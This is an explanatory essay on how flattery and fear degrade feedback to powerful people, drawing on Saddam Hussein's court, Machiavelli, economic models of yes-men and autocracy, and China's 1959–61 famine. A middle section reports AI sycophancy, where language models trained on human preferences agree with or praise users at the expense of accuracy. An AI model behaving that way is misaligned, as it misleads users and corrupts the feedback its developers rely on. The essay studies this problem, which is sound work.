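# Flattery, yes-men and degraded feedback around powerful people and AI systems

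## How feedback reaches a powerful person or system

Feedback is any signal that a person or system uses to learn how well it is doing, such as a report, a rating, an objection or a measured result. Rulers, commanders and chief executives get much of their feedback from people who have something to lose by displeasing them, and these people often soften, filter or invent what they pass on. Historians, economists and psychologists have studied this problem in rulers' courts, companies and cockpits. More recently, AI researchers have found a related problem in systems that learn from human approval.

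On 23 December 1995 Saddam Hussein and most of Iraq's military leadership attended a conference at which three officers were due to speak. Raad Hamdani, later a corps commander in the Republican Guard, went first. He said that the gap between Iraqi and American forces was growing, that the Americans could see and destroy any large formation Iraq built, and that the army should become light infantry and prepare for a guerrilla war. Saddam grew angry and called Hamdani a mental hostage of American thinking. The other two speakers, who had planned to say something similar, changed their reports. The air force was due to deliver its own report about two days later, which concluded that a lack of parts and training would finish it by the end of 1996. Its officers rewrote the conclusion, and Saddam was told that the air force would be stronger by then.

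An AI system that keeps learning from people also depends on what those people choose to tell it. The feedback it receives might get worse as its influence over them grows, as has often happened with rulers and chief executives.

The story of the conference comes from the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a two-year study in which a US military research team interviewed dozens of senior Iraqis and read thousands of captured documents. Defeated officers have a reason to blame their leader, so single anecdotes deserve some caution, but ministers, generals and Saddam's secretary gave broadly similar accounts.

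### Four ways feedback degrades

Feedback can degrade by omission, by falsification, by the replacement of honest people, and by shared belief. Saddam's government supplies a case of each.

- Omission: before the 1991 Gulf War, a brigadier general recalled, no senior officer dared suggest to Saddam that Iraq leave Kuwait before the American deadline.
- Falsification: army units always reported their morale, training and equipment as "good" or "very good".
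- Replacement: Saddam fired the army chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, who had warned him in 1990 that Iraq would lose a war with the United States.
- Shared belief: in April 2003 many insiders believed the information minister's denial that American forces had entered Baghdad, and a party militia commander was astonished to run into one of their tanks in the city centre.

These cases differ in who still knew the truth. The air force officers who rewrote their report knew what state their aircraft were in, and a ruler who made honesty safe could in principle have learned it from them. Once al-Khazraji had gone, nobody left in the room had the knowledge. The militia commander sincerely shared the ruler's view, so he was hiding nothing. In a case like his, a promise that nobody will suffer for candour brings out nothing new. Only an independent check will help, meaning evidence about results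 that does not pass through people who depend on the one being judged. The arrival of enemy tanks provides such evidence, but late. Saddam once had a more readily available check. According to the secretary, he used to visit units and talk with the troops, and only later came to rely on written reports.

The four also reinforce one another. Saddam rebuked one man in 1995, and everyone who watched drew the lesson. Gatekeepers spread that lesson to others. In December 2002, months before the American invasion, some Republican Guard commanders had worked up the courage to describe the army's real condition to Saddam, but the secretary met them before the meeting and told them, "You must make him happy." They went in and lied. In a long chain of command, each rank can add its own distortion. A general in the air defence forces described officers lying to one another from the first lieutenant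 upward. If each of six ranks adds 10 per cent to the figure it receives, the figure that reaches the top is 77 per cent too high.

Saddam also received good feedback and wasted it. Hamdani and al-Khazraji told him the truth. Several division commanders gently did the same in 1994, when he proposed to invade Kuwait a second time, and he answered that they thought in numbers while he saw a spiritual battle. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis doubts that accurate information would have saved him. He punished the people who brought him good feedback, which also made later reports worse.

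### Machiavelli on flatterers

Niccolò Machiavelli devoted a chapter of *The Prince*, written around 1513, to flattery. He argues that courts are full of flatterers because men are so pleased with their own affairs, and so mistaken about them, that they can hardly defend themselves against flattery. In his view, a prince's only protection is to let people understand that the truth does not offend him, but if everyone may tell him the truth, he soon loses their respect.

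Machiavelli's remedy for flattery is a small council. The prince chooses a few wise men and allows only them to speak plainly, and only on matters he raises. He must question them about everything, listen patiently and make up his own mind. Each adviser should see that "the more freely he shall speak, the more he shall be preferred", and the prince should show his anger when he finds that someone has kept the truth from him. Like any courtier, the advisers still stand to lose if they displease the prince, but now withholding the truth is what displeases him.

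Machiavelli recommends that a ruler ask for advice on questions of his own choosing and reward people for speaking freely. An episode from 1982 shows why the reward matters. At a low point in the war with Iran, Saddam Hussein asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that he step down for a while and return after the peace. Saddam had him killed, and the rest of the cabinet then agreed unanimously that Saddam should stay.

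Even a prince who follows Machiavelli's advice faithfully has two difficulties. He hears only about what he asks, and he is unlikely to ask about a danger that nobody has mentioned to him. He must also be able to tell candour from a good imitation of it. Machiavelli concedes the second difficulty. Advisers, he says, think of their own interests, and a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice, unless he happens to hand everything to one prudent man, who would soon take the state from him. Good counsel therefore depends on the prince's wisdom, which Machiavelli treats as something a prince has or lacks. If years of flattery can wear that wisdom away, through false information, reward or an inflated self-image, then flattery weakens the judgement a prince needs to guard against it.

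### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that produces text by calculating, from the words so far, what is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that set the strength of the connections in its network. Training adjusts these numbers.

Developers begin with pre-training. They run enormous quantities of text through the network, and after each wrong prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At this stage the model is learning to continue existing text, and nobody is judging its answers.

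Judgment enters in post-training, where developers use a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more likely and others less. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers usually fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices, so that it can score answers no human has seen. A common way to do this, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that

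P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to choose either answer, and the more often they pick A over B, the further A's score must rise above B's. An algorithm then changes the language model's weights so that its answers earn higher scores. The formula has no term for truth, so an answer's score goes up even when raters like it for a bad reason.

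For mathematics and programming, developers can reward a correct result or code that passes its tests, which is much closer to an independent check than opinion is. They can also use other AI models to score answers, but those scores are only as good as the models' judgment.

Developers normally release a trained model with fixed weights. A user's praise or scolding becomes part of the text the model works from in that conversation, but doesn't change the weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, list the reasons developers seldom update a released model: the cost of the training machinery, the risk that new learning will overwrite old skills, and the need to repeat evaluation and safety work each time. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) emphasizes the last reason. A released model's test reports, security reviews and sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights, so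 changing the weights voids them.

User feedback can still reach an AI system by three routes. The oldest is periodic retraining, in which the developer collects ratings and conversations over some weeks or months, trains a new version and tests it before release. This gives the developer time to notice problems, if someone checks for them.

Continual learning updates a model repeatedly at shorter intervals, using data gathered while people use it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, does this with its programming model Composer. Engineers collect billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' interactions with the current version, turn the users' responses into reward signals, adjust all the weights, test the result and release it, as often as every five hours. For Tab, a smaller model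 that suggests code as the user types, Cursor reports that releasing a version and gathering the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This differs from periodic retraining only in degree, because each version of Composer still has fixed weights for the few hours it is in use and must pass tests before release.

With stored memory, the system saves notes and the model reads the relevant ones later, while its weights stay the same. In a chat product, the notes typically concern one user and affect only that user's conversations. Notes can also hold lessons that many users share. Tablan and colleagues gave customer-service agents a shared store of short written rules, which the agents added to after each task once they knew whether it had succeeded. On a simulated banking test, this raised one model's success rate to 1.6 times its starting level, and to 2.6 times when the agents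 also saw the correct solution after a failure. However, a program that was always right judged whether each task had succeeded. If a human customer judged instead, the rules would be only as reliable as the customer's account of what happened.

### AI that flatters people, and people who flatter AI

In a court, a courtier flatters the prince. An AI model can be the flatterer or the one being flattered, and people often confuse the two cases.

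Researchers have documented sycophancy in many AI models, meaning a tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. People could also flatter a model, or simply defer to it. Strictly, flattery is exaggerated praise given to win favour, so people would flatter a model only if they believed its favour was worth having. They could defer to it without wanting its favour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence of "automation bias", the tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny. People who trust a model in this way don't object to its outputs, and a developer who collects reactions may count their silence as approval.

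Sycophancy in an AI model can tell us about the feedback the model receives, because the reward signal used in training is a leading suspected cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews research that examined existing preference data and found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer six times in ten when two answers are otherwise equally good. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives agreement an advantage of about 0.41 in the score. Developers normally add a penalty that holds the model near its earlier behaviour. In the idealised case, with the strength of that penalty set at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by about 58. The raters' mild lean would therefore make a model that used to agree half the time agree 98 per cent of the time.

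It is less certain how much of the sycophancy in real products arises this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds grow stronger after training on human preferences, but that it is often unclear whether this is due to the learned reward, the training algorithm or both. Unlike a courtier, a paid rater loses nothing by marking an answer down. Sycophancy is therefore good evidence that a reward signal can go wrong without any power involved, but it leaves open whether power would make the problem worse.

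There is much less evidence on people who soften their reactions to an AI. In one of the few relevant experiments, Kongsilp (2026, *Learning through Discernment*) had small language models work through simulated tasks by day and retrained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one set of runs, the judge was a separate model that read the users' reactions. On a shopping test, an early version of this judge misclassified polite resignation as success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. Across 97 shopping runs, models trained on a larger share of failed attempts tended to end up worse (rank correlation of −0.81).

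Kongsilp also ran a customer-service test in which the customer could not see whether the task had been done. Although the judge read the customers' reactions correctly, 80 per cent of the lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The customers did not know the agent had failed, so their thanks were not flattery. They were also simulated, so the experimenter partly chose their manners, and they had nothing to lose by complaining.

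## Two economic models of why advice to the powerful gets worse

Unlike Kongsilp's simulated customers, workers and ministers have something to lose by displeasing the person they report to. Economists have built models of how this affects advice. These models specify what each person knows and wants, then derive what each would do if they pursued their own interests intelligently. They can't prove that real people behave this way, but they can show which conditions are enough to spoil advice and which remedies would work then. In one well-known model, an adviser who knows the truth bends his report towards the boss's opinion. In a newer one, a ruler deliberately picks an adviser who knows less.

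### A worker paid for agreeing with the boss

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies firms that rely on subjective evaluation, in which a supervisor judges how well a worker has done. The economist Robin Hanson gives a simple version of the model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine. A worker can investigate, and the harder he works, the smaller his error. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so she can't pay the worker for being right. She can only compare his report with her own estimate, and she pays him more the closer the two are.

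If the worker knows nothing about her estimate, this scheme works well. Both are estimating the same number, so his best guess at her figure is his own finding, and he earns most by investigating carefully and reporting what he finds. The scheme starts to fail when he picks up a hint of what she thinks, perhaps from a remark in a meeting.

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from Prendergast's paper. The worker's investigation gives 100, with an error variance (the average squared error) of 1. The boss's estimate has an error variance of 4. The worker has a hint that the boss's estimate is 130, and the hint has a further error variance of 1. Neither knows anything else about the true number. The unit of the variances is arbitrary because only their ratios affect the reports.

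Suppose that the worker wants to be right. The boss's view is evidence about the truth, so he should give the hint some weight. As evidence about the truth, however, it contains both her error and its own, for a total variance of 5. Dividing each figure by its error variance gives his best honest estimate:

(100/1 + 130/5) / (1/1 + 1/5) = 105

Now suppose that he wants to match the boss. As a guide to her estimate, the hint has an error variance of only 1. His own finding has one of 5, because it can miss her estimate through his error or through hers. The weights swap places:

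(100/5 + 130/1) / (1/5 + 1/1) = 125

He believes 105 and reports 125. The gap of 20 is opinion conformity, which means voicing more agreement with someone than one really has, to win favour. The move from 100 to 105 is ordinary learning from a colleague. An outsider who saw only that the report was close to the boss's view could not tell how much of the agreement came from learning and how much from conformity.

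The problem gets worse when the worker depends more on the boss and when he has a better hint of her estimate. A real worker may dislike being wrong as well as being out of favour. If he minds both equally, and each penalty grows with the square of the miss, he reports 115. If favour matters four times as much to him as accuracy, he reports 121. The more he stands to lose by displeasing the boss, the further he bends his report. If the hint is vague, with an error variance of 20, the report that best matches the boss's estimate is only 106. If the hint is perfect, that report is exactly her estimate, whatever he found, so he has no reason to investigate.

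### What a rational boss can recover

The boss in Prendergast's model understands the worker's incentives. In the illustration, she knows that his report is one part his finding and five parts the hint about her estimate. She can multiply the report by six and subtract five times her estimate, which leaves his finding plus five times the error in the hint. If her estimate is 128 and he reports 125, she gets 6 × 125 − 5 × 128 = 110, although he found 100. She can't do better, because she doesn't know how large the error in the hint was.

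The figure she recovers has an error variance of 26, so she gives it little weight beside her own estimate, and her final answer is 125.6. The careful investigation she paid for has reduced her error variance only from 4 to about 3.5. If the worker had reported his honest 105, the variance would have fallen to about 0.8.

The boss is still not systematically misled. The worker overestimates her figure on some occasions and underestimates it on others, so her errors cancel out over many decisions. In this example, a boss who mistook the 125 for the worker's plain finding would also arrive at 125.6, but she would be far too sure of it. She would believe that the error variance was 0.8, because she would be counting her own opinion, repeated back to her, as a second source.

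The errors cancel out only if the boss's own mistakes do. Suppose wishful thinking makes her estimate 30 too high without her knowing. The worker's report is then about 25 too high on average, and her final answer about 26 too high. If he had told her what he found, her answer would have been only 6 too high. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, suggest that Mao Zedong's wishful thinking kept him from correcting for inflated grain reports before and during China's famine.

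### Why a firm may prefer weak incentives

A firm can restore honesty by paying a flat wage. The worker then gains nothing by agreeing with the boss, but he also gains nothing by investigating carefully. Prendergast shows that a firm may still do best to give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty.

In the illustration, suppose that a flat wage makes the worker careless and triples his error variance to 3, but he now reports what he finds. The boss's final error variance is about 1.7, half of what it was when he was diligent but conformed. Incentive pay would give her better information only if the worker's error variance under a flat wage rose above 26. Prendergast's explanation for weak incentives holds even for workers who are indifferent to risk, whereas economists often explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of uncertain pay. The model also implies that firms with this problem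 will probably centralize decisions more than they otherwise would.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a firm does not have to choose between effort and honesty, because an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, leads the worker both to exert effort and to tell the truth. If they are right, the trade-off comes from the kind of contract a firm uses and is not an unavoidable result of subjective evaluation. Such a contract helps only if the worker can trust the boss to honour it. An employee can sometimes take a company to court, but Saddam Hussein's health minister had no such protection when Saddam asked for candour.

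### How well the model fits real bosses

There is good evidence that people work to please an evaluator, as the model assumes. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* reports a randomized field experiment among local civil servants in China. They tried to influence the particular person who evaluated them, partly by shifting effort to tasks that this person cared about and could observe. However, shifting effort between tasks is different from misreporting a fact.

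Wanting to look good can lead an adviser to exaggerate instead of agree. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model an AI company that wants its product to look reliable. In their model, the company's best policy is to exaggerate answers away from what the user expects, unless users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones.

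Hanson's more basic objection is that if Prendergast's account were complete, bosses would hide their opinions until the last moment, because every hint spoils the reports they are paying for. They would also keep workers from comparing notes, so that they could judge each report by how closely it matched the others. But real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain and encourage their subordinates to talk to one another.

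Hanson suggests that these bosses want the agreement. It may display their dominance, and it may also protect them from their own superiors, who will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with him. Even a chief executive has investors, customers and suppliers to impress. Hanson gives no data, but his explanation fits Saddam's conference of December 1995, where Saddam made his displeasure obvious, better than Prendergast's model does. Remedies that assume the boss wants the truth, such as an integrity contract, will fail with a boss who wants agreement.

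Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, argues that the real problem lies in government, because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face little or no such pressure. Profit and loss do provide an independent check, and a boss who could see the result of each decision could pay for accuracy instead of agreement. But a company's annual loss seldom shows which reports employees distorted, and bankruptcy comes too late to help the firm. Block's argument is stronger as a reason to expect worse advice in governments than in firms, especially those governments that nobody can vote out.

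### A ruler who prefers an adviser who knows less

The boss in Prendergast's model wants to know the truth. A dictator may want to know it too, but have good reason to fear anyone who can find it out. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) builds a theory on this fear. The outcome is what Egorov and Sonin call a "degenerate autocracy", a stage in which a regime becomes more repressive while its decisions get worse.

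In each period, the ruler is vulnerable to a challenger with probability q, but she cannot tell whether she is. She can choose a safe policy, which has a cost but always keeps her in power, or a risky policy, which costs nothing but leads to her losing office if she is vulnerable. She appoints an adviser to help her decide. His competence, θ, is the probability that he correctly judges whether she is vulnerable, and it ranges from one half (no better than a coin toss) to 1.

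An adviser who sees danger can sell that knowledge to the other side. If he warns the ruler, she takes the safe policy, survives and pays him a wage w. If he assures her that all is well, she takes the risky policy. Should she really be vulnerable, she falls, and the challenger gives him a reward R. Should he have misread the situation, she survives, discovers the lie and inflicts a punishment π. He knows the size of R when he decides, and she does not. He betrays her if

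R > w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π)

The term in square brackets is the odds that the adviser's alarm is false. A very competent adviser seldom raises a false alarm, so when he sees danger he can be nearly certain that the ruler will fall, and a modest reward is enough to make him betray her. A mediocre adviser doesn't trust his own judgment, so he stays loyal for fear that she will survive and punish him.

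Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off the ruler faces in choosing between an expert and a loyalist. She is vulnerable 30 per cent of the time, and the punishment is as bad as losing twelve wages. The betrayal rates in the table are assumptions about how often challengers offer enough to induce betrayal, and the other results follow from the model.

| | Expert | Loyalist |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the situation correctly | 95% | 80% |
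| Chance that the danger is real when he sees it | 89% | 63% |
| Reward above which he betrays her | 2.6 wages | 8.6 wages |
| Betrays her when he sees danger (assumed) | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that she loses power | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| Chance that she pays for the safe policy | 24% | 38% |

The ruler is more likely to lose power with the expert than with the loyalist, even though the expert makes far fewer mistakes. Most of the danger from the expert comes from treachery, while the danger from the loyalist comes almost entirely from honest mistakes. The loyalist's false alarms also make her pay for safety she doesn't need.

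Her choice depends on the stakes, meaning how much worse off she would be out of power than in it. If losing power is four times as bad as adopting the safe policy, her average loss, in units of the safe policy's cost, is 0.59 with the expert and 0.63 with the loyalist, so she appoints the expert. If it is eight times as bad, the losses are 0.93 and 0.88, so she appoints the loyalist. Egorov and Sonin prove that, in general, a ruler chooses a less competent adviser when the stakes are higher. A costlier safe policy has the opposite effect, because needless alarms then hurt her more.

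Many earlier models of dictatorship include this trade-off between loyalty and competence. Egorov and Sonin add an explanation of why the stakes are high.

### How repression raises the stakes

After each power struggle in the model, the winner decides whether to spare the loser or execute them. The cycle runs as follows.

1. A ruler defeats a challenger and executes them. This rival can never return, and for a while there may be no new one.
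2. The execution gives her a reputation for repression that she cannot undo. Whoever overthrows her now has a reason to kill her, since she would probably kill them if she ever came back.
3. Losing office used to mean a spell in opposition with some hope of return. It now means death, so the stakes rise.
4. She can no longer afford the risk of betrayal, and appoints a loyalist in place of an expert.
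5. The loyalist misreads more situations, so bad decisions become more likely. When she defeats the next rival, she executes them too, because her reputation has nothing left to lose.

The ruler behaves rationally at every step. She executes the rival to make herself safer and ends up with poor advice and a much worse fate if she falls.

In the formal model, a ruler either has a history of repression or doesn't, and the competence of her advisers drops when she acquires one and then stays at the lower level. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov describes a more gradual spiral in which bad advice causes problems, the problems make the ruler more paranoid, and the circle around the ruler shrinks. A slow decline over twenty years is a plausible extension of the model, but it does not follow from its equations.

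Repression is not inevitable. If the losers of a power struggle can expect mercy, the winner has a reason to avoid a record of repression, and with less to fear she can employ experts. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once. Mercy can survive in more circumstances when repression does little to prevent new challenges and when its victims suffer more, because a reputation for repression then does a ruler more harm than good. But universal repression is always a possible outcome too, because a ruler who expects to die on losing power, whatever she has done, gains nothing by sparing a rival.

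A council of advisers, which Machiavelli recommended, helps to some extent. Its members can pool what they know, and they would have to coordinate to plot against the ruler, so she can safely appoint more competent people than if she had a single adviser. But she still chooses less competent advisers when the stakes are higher. Term limits may help more. Egorov argues in Kellogg Insight that China's previous three presidents kept the spiral in check by each leaving after about a decade, and that the country may be losing this protection under Xi Jinping, who has removed the limit.

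### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Many analysts had thought Vladimir Putin was bluffing, because a war would harm both sides so much that a compromise looked better for each. Egorov and Sonin regard the decision to invade as close to an unforced error. It led to the bloodiest and costliest war between states since the Second World War, and almost a million Russians left the country in the first two years.

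Much of their evidence concerns the people around Putin. Over a quarter of a century, they write, he came to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials. He gave high government posts to low-ranking security officers and to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored the public and private advice of military and foreign-policy experts unless it fully supported the war. Egorov thinks that in Putin's first term, by contrast, economic policy was fairly sound and the government did not waste its oil revenue.

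The appointments fit the theory well, but the ignored experts fit it less well, because Putin had some competent advice and disregarded it. Saddam did the same with the warnings of Hamdani and al-Khazraji. The theory explains why a ruler may have nobody capable of giving good advice, but not why he dismisses good advice when he gets it.

The model is also less closely tied to the war than the paper's title suggests. In the formal argument, the ruler wants a less competent adviser because of the risk of betrayal. But Egorov and Sonin say that disasters such as the invasion "do not come from treason" but from an inner circle that failed to warn of the consequences. In their account, a ruler who appoints mediocre people to protect herself from plots later makes worse decisions about matters unrelated to plots. That is reasonable, but they argue it in words and do not derive it from the model.

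The decision to invade may also have served Putin's aims. Egorov and Sonin judge it by the damage to his regime and its officials. A leader who cared more about territory or his place in history might have ordered the same invasion with an accurate idea of the costs, and bad advice would then explain little. They concede part of this in a footnote, which accepts that for every disaster they discuss, there are arguments that the decision was justified when it was made. In March 2026 they also wrote that nobody could yet determine the war's exact outcome.

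To settle the question, historians would need to know what Putin's advisers told him and what he expected to happen. The captured documents and interviews from Iraq provide such evidence about Saddam. For Putin, Egorov and Sonin rely largely on journalism and on what they call "anecdotal evidence" of botched intelligence work. This evidence suggests that bad advice probably contributed to the invasion, but it can't show that better advice would have prevented it.

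Their other examples have a different weakness. Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Saddam's invasion of Kuwait and Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands are famous because they went wrong, and a list of disasters cannot show how often repressive rulers decide well. In the working-paper version of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) wrote that "many, if not most" personalistic dictatorships end in a disastrous decision. The 2026 version says only "many", but it cites broader research by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, who found that authoritarian rulers increasingly pursue bad policy towards the end of their tenure. The theory predicts this pattern, but age or isolation could also produce it. Francisco Franco departed from the pattern by bringing in competent reformers late in his rule in Spain, but he did so after a sharp fall in repression, which is consistent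 with the theory.

### Why the two problems need different remedies

Prendergast's worker, like the Iraqi air force officers, knows more than he reports. He would report honestly if the boss hid her opinion or stopped paying him to agree with her. Egorov and Sonin's ruler has appointed an adviser who lacks the knowledge. To get better advice, she would have to appoint someone more competent, which she will not dare to do while losing office could get her killed.

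Egorov calls the people around Putin yes-men, but the loyal adviser in his model does not flatter. Modelling a loyalist who also flatters requires combining the two models. Suppose the boss in the numerical illustration replaces her worker with a loyalist whose error variance is 9. Even if he reports his findings frankly, her final error variance is about 2.8, compared with 0.8 with a frank expert. If he also bends his report towards her view, she learns even less.

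The models also differ on how power affects advice. In Prendergast's, advice gets worse as subordinates care more about the boss's approval and get better at guessing her opinion, which both tend to happen as she becomes more important to them. In Egorov and Sonin's, advice gets worse because rulers who fear losing power choose less competent advisers. A powerful ruler who could leave office safely would still choose competent ones, while a much weaker ruler who expected to be killed if he lost power would not.

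## Inflated grain reports in China's famine of 1959–1961

The models by Prendergast and by Egorov and Sonin each have one boss and one adviser. But in China in 1958, a harvest report passed from the village through the commune, county and province before reaching Communist Party leader Mao Zedong, and officials at each level had a reason to raise the figure. That year Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize the country rapidly and move peasants into communes, large collectives that took over their land, tools and meals. Most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from 16 million to 45 million.

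### How the figures rose

On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a record wheat harvest of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. Fan and colleagues list claims from other places that broke the record on 11, 18 and 30 June and raised it to 64 tonnes per hectare by 22 September. They also list rice claims, which rose from about 25 tonnes per hectare on 12 July to about 450 tonnes on 5 September. Officials called such claims "launching sputniks", after the Soviet satellite, and the Party's newspaper celebrated them in hundreds of articles.

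The totals for whole provinces were also badly wrong. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures over-reported their 1958 harvest. The table gives figures for five of them, in millions of tonnes.

| Province | Reported harvest | Actual harvest | Over-reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 307.8% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177.5% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100.4% |
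| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83.3% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13.4% |

Leaders in Beijing knew that officials were exaggerating, and tried to allow for it. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, gave Mao a corrected estimate of the national harvest of 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million, so even the guaranteed minimum was 88 per cent too high. Unlike the boss in Prendergast's model, Tan could not tell how much officials had exaggerated. Some provinces exaggerated by 13 per cent and others by 300, so no single discount would have given him the right figure for each.

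An official who had exaggerated a harvest could not easily retract the figure. Until 1957 the state had based each area's grain quota on its normal yield in earlier years. From 1958 it used the estimated output for the coming year. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that it demanded 80 to 90 per cent of the surplus. If a commune grew 100 tonnes and needed 70 for food, seed and animals, its surplus was 30 tonnes. At a rate of 85 per cent, the state would take 25.5 tonnes and the commune would keep 74.5. If its officials reported 150 tonnes, the surplus on paper would be 80, so the state would demand 68 and the commune would keep 32. Many officials who had over-reported accused peasants of hiding the missing grain and ransacked their homes for it.

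The reports also changed what China planted and sold. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with all the grain, and Mao proposed sowing less. The area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 128 million in 1958 and 116 million in 1959. The loss of about 41 million farm workers between 1957 and 1958, many of whom left to make iron and steel, may explain part of this fall. In 1959 grain output fell by 15 per cent, yet net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes, the highest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. At the lowest official ration for a city adult, 165 kilograms a year, the exported grain would have fed 25 million people for a year.

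### Why cautious officials kept quiet

In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the Party and then turned on the critics. The Anti-Rightist Campaign branded about half a million people as "rightists", and many lost their jobs and went to labour camps. According to the researchers He and Wu, the main ground for the label was criticizing official policy, especially on grain. Early in 1958 Mao made Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, two senior colleagues who had urged a slower pace, confess to mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, who had strongly backed Mao, rose to the Politburo, the Party's top committee.

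Lower-ranking officials were also punished for reporting bad news. In February 1958 a local official in Yunnan province reported that exhausted and underfed workers were dying at a reservoir site in Luliang county. His superiors denounced him for undermining the Great Leap Forward, and purged others who later reported the problem. Party archives that Zhou Xun (2016) cites in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* record nearly 24,000 deaths in the region by mid-August. Xie Fuzhi, the provincial leader whose irrigation scheme had caused the deaths, soon became minister of public security.

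He and Wu tested whether fear of a purge affected what officials did, using records from about 1,400 counties. They compared a county with 226 victims of the Anti-Rightist Campaign with an otherwise similar county that had 55. During the Great Leap Forward, the state was 11 percentage points more likely to take so much grain from the first county that less than 165 kilograms per person remained. The first county's predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand, compared with 26 in the second. Counties with more victims were also more likely to announce record yields, although this link is statistically weaker. Two earlier waves of repression unrelated to grain policy show no such pattern, so the counties with more Anti-Rightist victims were probably not just more violent or zealous in general.

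The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the false yield reports in a letter to Mao at a Party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, but did not mention famine. Mao purged him and began a second, harsher campaign, in which the Party labelled millions of its own officials as "rightists". In 1961 it admitted that it had wrongly labelled 70 per cent of 3.65 million of these officials (Bernstein, 2013, *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*).

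### The checks that had gone

In many countries a food shortage would have shown up in prices. China had closed its private grain markets in 1953, and the state set grain prices, so scarcity could not raise them. The state also controlled the newspapers. Leaders from Beijing still toured the countryside, but local officials staged what they saw.

The national statistics office had no field staff and relied on local bureaus that answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever would please their leaders and to keep the real figures to themselves in case Beijing later asked for them. Some provincial offices therefore had accurate figures that Beijing could have obtained.

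A Party secretary in Guizhou had the police seize about 100 letters from ordinary people, including one to Mao that described mass starvation. The man who wrote it was sentenced to hard labour. Other letters got through. In Shandong, which had just reported four times its real harvest, the provincial Party committee received 266 letters about food shortages in the first half of February 1959. Some had been passed down by the Central Committee in Beijing.

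### Inferring what officials knew from what they did

No document records what Mao believed from month to month, so Fan and colleagues looked at what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. They call this four-step method "revealed knowledge".

1. Beijing decided how much grain each province sent to other provinces and abroad. If it knew that a province was starving, it should have taken less grain from there.
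2. From 1958 provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to peasants who were short of food. They also ran the granaries and could draw on them without telling Beijing. If they knew about the hunger, they should have sold back more where it was worse.
3. Fan and colleagues measured the severity of the famine in four ways: lost grain output, official death rates, the number of people born in each year who appear in a later census, and deaths of young children recorded in a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women. Researchers and officials compiled or corrected these figures long afterwards, so Beijing did not have them during the famine.
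4. They then estimated how closely each flow of grain followed severity across the provinces, with a separate coefficient β for every year from 1954 to 1966:

flow = province effect + year effect + β × severity + controls + error

The province effect removes lasting differences between provinces, and the year effect removes changes common to all provinces. The controls include population, the share of people living in cities, the amount of grain the state collected, and rainfall.

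The next table uses lost output as the measure of severity. Each figure is the change in the flow, in tonnes, for every 100 tonnes of output that a province had lost.

| Year | Grain sent out of the province | Grain sold back to peasants |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (floods) | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 (floods) | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 (not significant) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (not significant) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not significant) | +11 |
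| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

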